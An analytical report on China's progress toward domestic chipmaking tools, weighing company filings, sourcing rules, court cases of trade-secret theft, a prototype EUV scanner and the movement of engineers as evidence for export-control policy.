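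The first cause, caution, matters a great deal for export controls because banning a valve that toolmakers import only out of caution sends their orders to a Chinese supplier that may already be good enough. A former NAURA employee described such caution in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), recalling that SMIC preferred American tools and hardly gave Chinese companies a chance until the 2023 restrictions. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in *American Affairs*, argues that Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to use domestic tools without US controls. Some of that caution has remained. In May 2026, SMIC's founder and AMEC's chief executive were still urging fabs to try domestic tools on their production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip*.

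### Which gaps have closed

DiskMFR's *China’s 35 Critical Technologies*, a vendor's blog post, counted at least 21 of the 35 as overcome after about five years. The count is based on public announcements, and "overcome" may mean only that a Chinese product exists.

Progress on the chipmaking entries is uneven. Polishing has probably advanced the most, judging by Yole's figures for the Chinese market. Lithography is still a gap. SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner had reached the verification stage by February 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026), so it was not yet proven in production.

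People at SMIC and Hua Hong told China Daily of "significant progress" in photoresist. According to the same article, Jiangsu Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to develop resist for 193 nm light, earned a little over 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) from it in 2024, which suggests that fabs were still buying very little of it.

In early 2026, leading figures in the industry published a more recent account of what China lacks. The first author was SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan, and the others included the heads of NAURA and the memory-chip maker YMTC. As Pan and Chen reported for Reuters, the group wrote that Chinese institutions had made breakthroughs in EUV light sources, wafer stages and optics but had not combined them into a working machine. The group also named design software, silicon wafers and specialist gases as bottlenecks.

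In 2018 the newspaper treated the stages themselves as the obstacle. If the executives are right, integration is now the harder problem, and a ban on any one scanner component will achieve less than it would have in 2018. But a breakthrough at an institute can be a single sample that works only briefly. The executives were also asking the government to pool money and staff to create "China's ASML", which is easier to justify if the parts are nearly ready.

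The targets of China's chip industry leaders may be more revealing than their account of progress. According to heise's *Lithography systems*, they want to consolidate China's own 28 nm technology and achieve stable production at 14 nm by 2030. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips with foreign machines, so these targets presumably refer to production that depends much less on those machines. Foreign fabs mastered 14 nm in the mid-2010s, yet the leaders set 2030 as their target even though they want to sound ambitious.

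### What companies tell investors

Company filings carry more legal weight than interviews. In Piotech's April 2026 share prospectus, for example, the directors accept liability for false statements and major omissions. This liability discourages lying, but a company can still be vague.

According to AMEC's annual report for 2025, materials, mostly bought-in parts, made up 89 per cent of the cost of the machines it sold. The company buys from more than 800 suppliers around the world, and the largest accounts for 10 per cent of purchases. The report lists the top five only as "Supplier One" to "Supplier Five" and does not give their countries. Shares of spending are little help in finding a chokepoint, because the lack of a cheap part, such as a flow controller, can delay an etcher.

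AMEC tells investors that trade friction poses a considerable risk to it as a few countries tighten their controls. It says it keeps several vendors for key components and is developing more Chinese ones, but it doesn't name the components, and almost any Chinese toolmaker could use the same wording.

The accounts are more useful for judging stockpiles. At the end of 2025 AMEC held 7.2 billion yuan of inventory, and the machines it sold that year had cost it 7.5 billion yuan to make:

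$$\frac{7.2}{7.5} \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 16 months. Inventory includes finished machines, and AMEC's stock of finished chambers rose by 37 per cent in 2025, so its stock of components probably shrank relative to production. AMEC does not seem to be hoarding parts in general, but it could still have five years' supply of one critical part, because that would barely change total inventory.

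Component makers such as CSL can be more forthcoming, because they market themselves as filling gaps in domestic supply. Regulators sometimes get companies to disclose more. In 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange questioned Shenyang Fortune Precision Equipment, which makes mechanical parts and gas-delivery systems, about its first annual loss since listing. Revenue had grown by 17 per cent, but the average price of its mechanical and electromechanical parts had fallen by 60 per cent and that of its gas systems by 23 per cent. A 60 per cent fall is probably too large to come from discounts alone, so the company may have sold many more small, simple parts. An analyst who saw only the revenue growth might have assumed that the company was moving to parts that are harder to make. Fortune Precision withheld some details from its published reply as commercial secrets.

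### AMEC's promises and plans

AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, has been much bolder in public than the company is in its filings. Li's *Restricted imported parts at AMEC can be 100% replaced domestically* reports that Yin told stock analysts in August 2023 that Chinese suppliers could replace 80 per cent of AMEC's restricted imported parts by the end of that year and all of them in the second half of 2024. In July 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's basic self-sufficiency in chip-making tools could come this summer, veteran says*, Yin said China could reach "basic self-sufficiency" in chipmaking tools that summer, though Yin had once expected it to take ten years. In the same article, Yin admitted to gaps in quality and reliability and thought that matching the world's best would take another five to ten years.

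AMEC's figure of 60 per cent for the Chinese share of its etcher parts dates from about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer* reports that the share was 80 per cent for the machines AMEC sells to LED makers. These figures are consistent with Yin's forecast, because Yin claimed only that AMEC could replace the restricted parts, not that it had. The other 40 per cent of etcher parts presumably included many that AMEC could still import freely, perhaps from Japan or Europe. If so, the forecast is of little use to officials in judging what a wider ban would do.

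Some outside evidence supports the idea that Chinese companies can replace parts under pressure. Sources told Reuters that NAURA had developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam etchers that Lam could no longer service. This suggests progress since Yole's 2024 assessment of Chinese chucks, though the sources did not say how long NAURA's chucks last or how many wafers they spoil.

In August 2026, Yin announced that AMEC aims to expand from 54 types of high-end tool to more than 100 within five years, partly by buying other companies. That would cover over 60 per cent of the categories of high-end equipment, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), though AMEC could offer a machine in most categories and still sell very few. TrendForce's *AMEC Targets 60% High-End Market Coverage Within Five Years*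 (2026) describes the same goal as covering 60 per cent of the market, which readers could mistake for a sales target.

AMEC also plans enough factory space to make at least 70 billion yuan's worth of tools a year. Its revenue was 12.4 billion yuan in 2025 and would need to grow by about 33 per cent a year until 2031 to use all that capacity, slightly below its average growth rate since 2012. The annual report lists sites already under construction in Guangzhou and Chengdu, and this construction is better evidence of intent than a percentage given in a speech.

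If materials stay at about 54 per cent of AMEC's revenue, as in 2025, the company would need about 38 billion yuan (more than $5 billion) of materials a year to produce 70 billion yuan of output. Chinese component makers would have to increase their sales to AMEC nearly sixfold just to keep their present share of its purchases. AMEC has told investors that it is considering buying companies that make key components.

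### Sourcing rules, targets and tenders

The best-known Chinese rule on domestic tools has no published text. Three unnamed people told Reuters in late 2025 that officials had recently begun requiring chipmakers to show, through procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment for new capacity would be Chinese, and that officials usually rejected applications that fell short. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) relays a similar account from the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, but that account may not be independent, since the article also repeats procurement figures that Reuters had published two weeks earlier. The database Global Trade Alert lists the rule as in force from 31 December 2025, but that is the date of the news, not of any regulation.

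The rule probably exists, because three people described how it works in some detail and it fits what Chinese fabs have been buying. It is less clear whether officials measure the Chinese share of equipment by number of machines or by value. A fab that buys 60 Chinese machines at $2 million each and 40 foreign ones at $10 million each would pass by number, with a Chinese share of 60 per cent, but fail by value, with 23 per cent.

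The exceptions to the rule are more useful than the rule itself for finding chokepoints. Officials relax the rule for advanced production lines because Chinese companies cannot yet supply everything those lines need. Since these officials would like fabs to use only domestic tools, the exceptions are credible evidence of what China lacks. A list of exceptions by type of tool would be close to an official list of those gaps, and a good target for intelligence collection.

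The longer-term targets have weaker or vaguer sources, and the two 70 per cent figures are easy to confuse.

| Rule or target | Scope | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% domestic tools | New capacity, relaxed for advanced lines | Three unnamed sources, via Reuters |
| 70% domestic tools by 2027 | Mature processes only | One trade outlet, Newsswitch, via TrendForce |
| About 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 | Part of a Huawei plan | Huawei's founder, via *Innovation under Pressure* |
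| A fully domestic tool supply chain | The city of Beijing | The city's published five-year plan, via Nikkei Asia |

Tender records are harder to slant, because buyers publish them to make purchases. Reuters found that state-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan (roughly $120 million), and took this as a sign of surging demand. The average order was worth about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, and the total would buy less than a third of one of ASML's most expensive EUV scanners. Most of these orders must therefore have been for parts, laboratory equipment or simple machines. The records show that many institutions are working on lithography, but they contain no sign that fabs are buying Chinese scanners for advanced production. Private companies such as Huawei may also buy without public tenders.

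### Motives and silence

China's semiconductor industry association put the domestic share of tools at 35 per cent in 2025, above a target of 30 per cent. Zhou and Li (2026), analysts at a Chinese broker, expected 22 per cent. They may have counted different things, but each figure also suited its source. The association could show that the target had been beaten, and the analysts were telling investors how much room Chinese toolmakers had left to grow.

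National pride often leads to exaggeration. When a Chinese lithography machine called Xizhi appeared in 2025, Chinese media presented it as a way around export controls and ASML, according to CSIS. Xizhi draws patterns with an electron beam, which is useful for research but far too slow for mass-producing chips.

Officials can also leave out a weakness. The China Association for Science and Technology published a later list of the chip industry's challenges that omitted lithography, the first item in the 2018 series. Tom's Hardware's *Key chipmaking tools are missing from China's new list* cites DIGITIMES' view that the association probably wanted to play down the effect of American sanctions. Companies also have a reason to withhold this information, since a toolmaker that names a foreign valve it can't replace would help American officials choose what to ban next.

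Disclosure has shrunk as controls have tightened. In 2024 the industry association told its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry, according to *Innovation under Pressure*. The Commerce Ministry later put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting on how Huawei's chips were made. TechInsights also supplied the sales data behind CSET's market shares, so the listing could make outside estimates worse. Huawei's work is probably the least visible. The essay describes a network of some two thousand companies around it, along with about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography, and Huawei has no public shareholders it must report to.

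## Documented cases of copying, theft and acquisition

Court records often include details companies would rather not publish, such as which files an engineer took and what a rival did with them. They mostly concern explicit knowledge, because a court can examine a drawing or a program more easily than an engineer's skill. They are less reliable evidence of how much the material helped the recipient, since a court can often convict without deciding this.

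### ASML's stolen software

A scanner blurs very fine patterns, so chipmakers alter the shapes on the photomask to compensate. Optical proximity correction software, which calculates these changes, brought in less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue. But an ASML executive testified at a 2018 trial in California that a chip made without it would not work.

The defendant, XTAL, was a Silicon Valley company founded in January 2014 by Zongchang Yu, a former ASML engineer. A month later Yu founded a second company, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, in Beijing. Bloomberg reconstructed the case from the trial transcripts in an article that CSET republished. XTAL recruited engineers from the ASML division that wrote the correction software, and one of them took all 2 million lines of its source code. ASML's forensic experts testified that this engineer then shared part of the code with about 30 people at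 XTAL and Dongfang. In January 2016 XTAL won a $27 million contract to supply Samsung with the same kind of software. ASML said its own had taken ten years and $100 million to develop.

XTAL's lawyer admitted the engineer had stolen the code but said nobody else at the company knew and XTAL never used it. The jury sided with ASML. In a statement on the final judgment, ASML (2019) said the $845 million award mainly reflected the research costs XTAL had saved. ASML could not collect the money because XTAL was bankrupt, but it took over XTAL's intellectual property. ASML also said it lost no business to XTAL, because the work for Samsung stopped once the theft was discovered.

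ASML's lawyer argued that XTAL had saved time largely by knowing which approaches did not work. This was a plaintiff's argument, but it is plausible because engineers' files often record failed designs that rarely leave any trace in the finished product.

What Dongfang gained is less clear. In 2019 it received a Chinese patent on optical proximity correction, and China's industry ministry later named it a "little giant", a label for promising smaller companies. ASML told investors in its 2021 annual report that Dongfang might be stealing its secrets. The California trial did not settle whether Dongfang's software drew on ASML's, because the judge limited ASML to its claims about XTAL.

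ASML has given two accounts of the motive for the theft. Its lawyer told the court that it was a plot to get technology for the Chinese government. Months later its chief executive said a handful of employees had robbed the company to enrich themselves. Neither account is neutral, because the lawyer was trying to win a case and the chief executive was running a company whose third-biggest market was China.

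In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It said the theft did not seem material to its business but might have broken export control rules. ASML didn't say what the data covered or who received them, so the disclosure is evidence that the channel exists but not of what Chinese toolmakers learned through it.

### Drawings and parts lists from South Korea

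Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, makes wafer-cleaning machines. According to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict 7 Executives of Domestic Company*, a former Semes researcher set up a rival company in 2019 and used Semes's secrets to build 14 cleaning machines worth about 71 billion won (roughly $50 million). The buyers included Chinese companies. Prosecutors say that after the researcher's arrest, a brother continued the business, first selling a disguised machine and then selling parts for factories in China to assemble. If prosecutors are right, stolen designs led to machines that customers bought, which is better evidence of a working product than the XTAL case offers.

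The group allegedly got some of the drawings from Semes's suppliers. Choi reported in *Samsung Electronics Subsidiary Technology Stolen to Manufacture 'Semiconductor Equipment'* that a 2022 indictment over Semes technology also named two employees of a parts supplier. A toolmaker has to give its suppliers drawings of the parts it wants, so its secrets can also leak through them. An assessment of knowledge channels that covered only toolmakers would miss the suppliers.

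Semes also developed a more advanced machine, which dries wafers with high-pressure carbon dioxide. At high pressure, carbon dioxide doesn't pull over tall, thin structures on a chip, as water can when it dries. A supplier to the memory-chip maker SK hynix used Semes's drawings to develop its own version for export to China, and also gave a Chinese chipmaker some of SK hynix's production recipes. The supplier's executives said the technology was their own. According to Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company*, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld prison terms of 12 to 18 months for four of the supplier's staff in June 2025. The appeal court had also convicted an employee whom the trial court acquitted. The convictions concern the machine's development and don't establish that a Chinese fab used one.

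The most useful case for studying components involves Eugene Technology, a South Korean maker of atomic layer deposition tools. In 2022 employees took 1,120 drawings of one of its tools and 130 drawings of a smaller unit, according to Biz Hankook's *State secrets stacked away on a server bound for China*. They also took a list of the tool's 3,200 parts, with the material, cost and supplier of each. The drawings went to Xincai, a new toolmaker in Shanghai, whose engineers used them to redraw their own designs. The Asia Business Daily's *Gang That Leaked Core Semiconductor Technology to China* reports that the defendants used the drawings to make equipment. Neither article establishes that Xincai finished a tool that worked in a fab.

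A toolmaker can learn from a list like that which valve to buy, from whom and at what price, but not how to make the valve. A company that copies a Korean tool part for part will need the same suppliers as the Korean company. Theft of this kind can therefore make component controls more effective, at least until the copier finds or develops substitutes. The list is also a good model for what officials should request from American and allied toolmakers, because it links every part of a tool to a supplier.

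The main defendant, a former Samsung manager called Kim, received a sentence of six years and four months in April 2026, after the Supreme Court ordered a retrial. Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* shows that the sentence also covered the leak of a Samsung memory-chip process to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. Its length is therefore a poor measure of how harmful the court considered the theft of the tool drawings.

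In a related case, another former Samsung employee, Jeon, testified that a CXMT chief executive had demanded Samsung's recipes and equipment information in 2016 and threatened to report Korean staff who refused. Direct testimony about a Chinese company asking for secrets is rare. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports that the court cut Jeon's sentence from seven years to five partly because Jeon had testified in another CXMT case, and a defendant who can get a shorter sentence by testifying has a reason to blame someone else. The recipe at issue filled only 12 pages of notes, so even a short document can evidently be very valuable to a chipmaker that already has the machines to use it.

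### What engineers can learn by taking a tool apart

A company that owns a foreign etcher can reverse engineer it without stealing anything. Its engineers can take the machine apart, measure the parts, analyse the materials, trace the wiring and read the suppliers' names off the labels.

A stolen drawing shows a part's tolerance, which is how far the part may differ from its intended size. Engineers can't easily recover the tolerance by measuring the part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they measure a shaft as 20.003 millimetres wide. A copy at exactly 20 millimetres will work if the designer asked for 20.000 millimetres, give or take 0.005, but it will fail if the designer asked for 20.003, give or take 0.001. Measuring the shafts of many machines would help, but a fab is unlikely to let anyone dismantle ten of its scanners.

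Disassembling a part also reveals little about how it was made. Engineers can measure how smooth a mirror is without learning how to polish one. Software is hard to recover because machines normally contain only the compiled version, which computers can run but people struggle to read. That makes source code, like ASML's, an obvious target for theft.

### China's prototype EUV scanner

The most ambitious known attempt at reverse engineering is a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power. When Reuters published the report in December 2025,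 the prototype was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes involving thousands of engineers.

**Components.** The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought second-hand parts made by ASML's suppliers. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who the final buyer was. Two sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. Reuters found that auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025.

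About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus. ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so most of the salvaged machines were probably DUV scanners. Reuters did not explain where the EUV components came from.

Salvaged parts can supply one prototype much more easily than a production line. A prototype needs a single set of parts, while a company that makes scanners needs new sets every month and spares for years. Controls that let a few second-hand parts through could therefore still prevent production, even if they do not stop a prototype.

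The sources said that the prototype lagged mainly because the team couldn't get optics like those from Zeiss. This fits the engineering evidence, since Zeiss makes its EUV optics for one customer and few of them could have reached the second-hand market. A state institute in Changchun fed the light into the prototype's own optical system, which got the machine running, but the optics still need a lot of work. Of all the components in the report, optics are the strongest candidate for a chokepoint.

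**People.** The sources also said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Some were recently retired, Chinese-born engineers who worked under false names to hide their identities even from colleagues. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, now heads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Engineers like these know which of a part's measurements matter and what tends to go wrong when it is installed.

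The salvaged parts would have been hard to understand without the veterans, who would have needed much longer without parts to work from. If the sources are right, controls that blocked either the parts or the veterans would have slowed the project, but it is impossible to say by how much because the project had both.

The Reuters report relies heavily on anonymous sources, though they gave specific details, and Reuters checked some of the background against patents, auction listings and recruitment notices. Nobody outside the project has published a measurement of the prototype's light. Reuters suggested that China might be years closer to independence in chips than analysts had thought. ASML's history is a reason for caution, because the company had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and the first commercial chips made with EUV came only in 2019. At that pace, China would produce its first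 commercial EUV chips in 2043. Chinese engineers should be faster because they know that EUV works and roughly how, but the 2028 target gives them three years to do what took ASML 18.

Nothing made public by early December 2026 indicates that the prototype has printed a working chip. The Chinese industry leaders may have meant this when they wrote in early 2026 that nobody had yet combined the light source, stage and optics into a working machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald in *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that China could build a one-off demonstration machine but was unlikely to have one fit for mass production within ten years. Ahn pointed to skills that cannot be learned by dismantling parts, such as managing the hydrogen inside the scanner and keeping stray particles out. A fab would also need masks and photoresists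 that work with the machine.

In autumn 2026 a separate Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source that it said produced more than 15 watts, without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to bring it to market. The published specifications suggest that the 15 watts are measured at the plasma, because the source turns a little over 2 per cent of a 1,000-watt laser's power into EUV light:

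$$1{,}000 \text{ W} \times 2\% = 20 \text{ W}$$

Less light would remain after the mirror that collects it. Early versions of one of ASML's production scanners had at least 125 watts at that point, which was still too little for high-volume manufacturing. The source's maker says that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese. If so, China has a supply chain for weak EUV sources, but that is little evidence of whether it can make the parts a powerful one would need.

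China is much further along with immersion DUV scanners. In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* gives a plan of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, which is low for mass production. The machines still need testing and are well behind ASML's. Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, the company whose prototype SMIC was testing. The graduates in Shenzhen take apart DUV components too, but no public evidence connects their work to Aishengna's scanner.

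### Buying a foreign toolmaker

An acquisition can legally transfer more knowledge than any theft. The buyer gets the drawings, source code, records of failed experiments and supplier contracts, and the engineers for as long as they stay. It also gets products that fabs already use. Beijing E-Town, the state-backed investor, paid $300 million for Mattson Technology in 2016, according to Evertiq's *Beijing E-Town sues Applied Materials over trade secrets leak* (2025). The judgment against XTAL, based on its saved research costs alone, was almost three times that price.

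The United States let the Mattson deal go ahead but intervened when a Chinese investment fund tried to buy Aixtron, a German company that makes deposition tools and had a subsidiary in California. In December 2016, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, President Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business, and the fund dropped its bid. The Treasury said the risk lay partly in the military uses of Aixtron's knowledge and experience, including what the American subsidiary contributed.

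A takeover can also open other channels for knowledge, because the acquired company keeps its offices near its competitors. In 2022 Applied Materials sued Mattson and an engineer, Canfeng Lai, who had left Applied to work there. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Mattson Technology, Inc. v. Applied Materials, Inc* (2023), Lai sent more than a dozen emails with confidential Applied documents to personal accounts before leaving. Lai admitted this but called the files souvenirs. Mattson had hired 17 Applied employees in 14 months, ten of them from Lai's group, which worked on deposition tools. Mattson made no deposition tools at the time, but its Chinese parent had announced plans to enter that market.

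Lai and Mattson both deny that any Applied information reached Mattson. The appeal court upheld an interim order that barred them from using the files. It held that the trial judge could reasonably expect that Applied would prove at least a threat of misuse, and that circumstantial evidence was enough to support that expectation. It did not find that Mattson had used the files or that they had appeared in a product. The hiring pattern may be more useful to an analyst than the files, because it suggests which skills E-Town thought it lacked.

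Mattson later sued Applied in California, and E-Town sued Applied in Beijing in 2025. China IP Law Update's *Beijing E-Town (Yitang) Sues Applied Materials for Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports that E-Town is seeking 99.99 million yuan (about $14 million). E-Town alleges that Applied hired two Mattson employees and then revealed Mattson's plasma technology in a Chinese patent application. Until a court rules on them, analysts should give Applied's complaint and E-Town's the same weight as evidence of theft.

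### Cases that never reach a court

Discovering a theft can depend on luck. In the Eugene Technology case, the first lead came from an insider at Xincai who gave data to prosecutors. South Korea detected 117 overseas leaks of industrial technology in the six years from 2017, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*, and the number it missed is unknown. Officials put the damage at about 26 trillion won, but they based this on expected sales and research spending, so the figure probably overstates the victims' losses.

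Nick Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage, told Bloomberg that many companies go to great lengths to hide such cases from investors and the public. A toolmaker with large sales in China has an extra reason to hide them.

Legal channels appear even less often in court records. A company that dismantles a scanner it owns has usually broken no law, and neither has an engineer who changes jobs and takes only their experience with them. Counting court cases would therefore overstate the importance of theft relative to purchases, reverse engineering and hiring.

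Enforcement priorities also affect the count. South Korean prosecutors adopted tougher rules on detention and sentencing for technology leaks, so a later rise in cases may reflect more effort by prosecutors rather than more theft. Courts also disagree about what the law protects. Two lower courts ruled that stolen designs for a fab's water-purification system were a trade secret but not protected "industrial technology", as Asia Business Daily's *Leaked Industrial Technology Subject to State Protection* reports. The Supreme Court overruled them in May 2026.

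Proving theft is also easier than proving a government was behind it. In August 2026 an American judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but threw out the espionage charges. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence did not prove that the engineer had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Companies steal from each other for commercial reasons too. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced a former employee of Tokyo Electron's local subsidiary to ten years for obtaining secrets from TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker. Taiwan News's coverage names a Japanese toolmaker but no Chinese recipient.

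Many accusations never lead to a ruling. Applied Materials accused AMEC's founders, who were former Applied employees, of using its secrets to obtain patents. McKenzie (2010), in *Applied Materials Ends Trade Secrets Suit With AMEC*, reported that the two companies ended the lawsuit in January 2010. AMEC has since become one of China's most successful toolmakers, but the lawsuit does not show how much, if at all, Applied's secrets contributed to that success.

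## Evidence on engineers, servicing and work with fabs

Most of what an engineer takes to a new job is tacit know-how, which is hard to measure. Some of the best evidence about how it passes between people comes from studies of lasers and atomic bombs.

### Copying lasers and bombs

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at five in North America. None of them had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visiting or phoning a laboratory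 with a working laser, or after someone moved from one laboratory to another. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what the written sources left out. A newcomer working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, which slowed the surge of current, and the laser didn't work. Scientists who had visited another laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and they built one too.

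The experts often didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found the machining impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Chinese engineers with a stolen drawing of an etcher face the same difficulty. Some of its tolerances may be much tighter than the machine needs, and someone from the original team may know which ones.

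The comparison with toolmaking is weaker in other ways. Nobody understands every part of an EUV scanner the way one person could understand a whole TEA laser, so a single recruit brings only part of the necessary skill. The scientists also tolerated unreliable lasers. One told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, and a fab would reject an etcher that worked so rarely. A toolmaker therefore probably needs more people than a laser laboratory did, and for longer.

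MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even bomb design depends on skills that could die out with the designers. Their main historical evidence is how long it took to copy the first American design. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also by MacKenzie and Spinardi, recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain's bomb also took longer, although several British scientists had worked on the American one.

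From the start, physicists underestimated the practical work of building the atomic bomb. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a cleaner example. It opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Livermore's first two tests failed, one with an explosion so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore was trying new designs, so this wasn't a pure test of copying.

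Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit know-how rarely stops a weapons programme but makes it slower, costlier and more prone to early failures. The same is probably true of Chinese toolmakers. They have an advantage over bomb designers because they can run test wafers every day and learn from the results, while nuclear tests are rare. They also have foreign machines to take apart. But an etcher has to give the same result on every wafer for months, whereas a bomb has to work only once.

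Dennis also points out that skill can end up inside equipment. Copying DNA once took a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Similarly, a fab that buys a scanner gets much of ASML's skill built into the machine. That helps the fab make chips, but it doesn't teach a Chinese toolmaker how to build a scanner.

### Counting the engineers

CSET estimated in March 2021 that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked at toolmakers outside China. The estimate predates the main American controls and the completion of the EUV prototype, which relied on ASML veterans.

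The definition also excludes engineers who were born in China but have become citizens of other countries, because it counts only Chinese nationals. Hunt and Zwetsloot (2020), in *The Chipmakers*, estimated that about 12,000 highly skilled workers in the American electronic components industry came from China, and that about half of them had become US citizens. If American toolmakers are similar, they employ about twice as many engineers from China as a count by nationality would show. The definition also covers only current staff at toolmakers, so it excludes retired engineers, some of whom joined the EUV project, and anyone at a component supplier such as Zeiss.

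Public data offer only a rough check. Hunt and Zwetsloot could find just one public American source that gave both a worker's employer and field of study, the records of green card applications. From 2010 to 2018 Applied Materials, KLA and Lam sponsored 555 technical applicants. Chinese citizens made up between 7 and 19 per cent of applicants, depending on the part of the chip industry:

$$555 \times 0.07 \approx 39 \qquad\qquad 555 \times 0.19 \approx 105$$

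The three largest American toolmakers probably sponsored between 39 and 105 Chinese engineers over nine years. This estimate neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 1,100, because it leaves out engineers on temporary visas and everyone working in Japan or the Netherlands.

In 2020 there was decent evidence that few Chinese engineers abroad returned to China. Hunt and Zwetsloot found that about 90 per cent of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in chip-related fields intended to stay. They also cited James Lewis of CSIS, who called China's talent programmes "good at recruitment, bad at retention" and observed that many recruits left again after a year or two.

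More recent data suggest that returning has become more common. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, looks at Chinese nationals with American doctorates in science and engineering. Fewer than 10 per cent of those who graduated in the early 2000s had left the United States five years later, compared with about 17 per cent of more recent graduates as of 2023. These figures cover all of science and engineering, and an engineer with 15 years at Lam may behave quite differently from a new graduate. Still, CSET's finding that few toolmaking engineers return is probably less true now than it was in 2021.

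A low rate of return is only partly reassuring, because a few returnees can matter a great deal. Hunt and Zwetsloot point to Taiwan, where returnees from the United States had founded 109 of the 222 companies in the Hsinchu Science Park by 1998. The best known is Morris Chang, who spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before founding TSMC. But TSMC buys its machines from toolmakers, so its success is weaker evidence of how much a few returnees could help a company that has to build them.

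Returnees' experience abroad may matter more than their number. Qiao, Ascani and colleagues (2025), in *Returnees and Innovation*, used LinkedIn and other data to study 2,499 listed Chinese companies from 2002 to 2016. They found that the effect on innovation differed between returnees who had worked abroad and those who had only studied there, and between managers and technical staff. Their data cover every industry and end before the main controls, but an analyst could repeat the study for AMEC, NAURA and Piotech.

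Patents would be another good source, because they name their inventors. A name that appears on Lam's patents until 2021 and on NAURA's from 2023 probably belongs to someone who moved. The inventor data in *The Chipmakers* cover 2000 to 2010, when China was losing tens of thousands of patent holders in electrical engineering, so they are too old to help. Common Chinese names would produce many false matches, so an analyst would need to check each match against the person's field and career. Searching patents or LinkedIn would not reliably find people like the engineers on the EUV project, some of whom worked under false names.

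### The 2022 rule on US persons

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted what "US persons", including citizens and green card holders, could do for advanced chip factories in China. The restrictions could apply even when no American goods were involved. They were part of a larger package, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) later amended. The rule is unusually interesting as evidence because it removed people as well as equipment.

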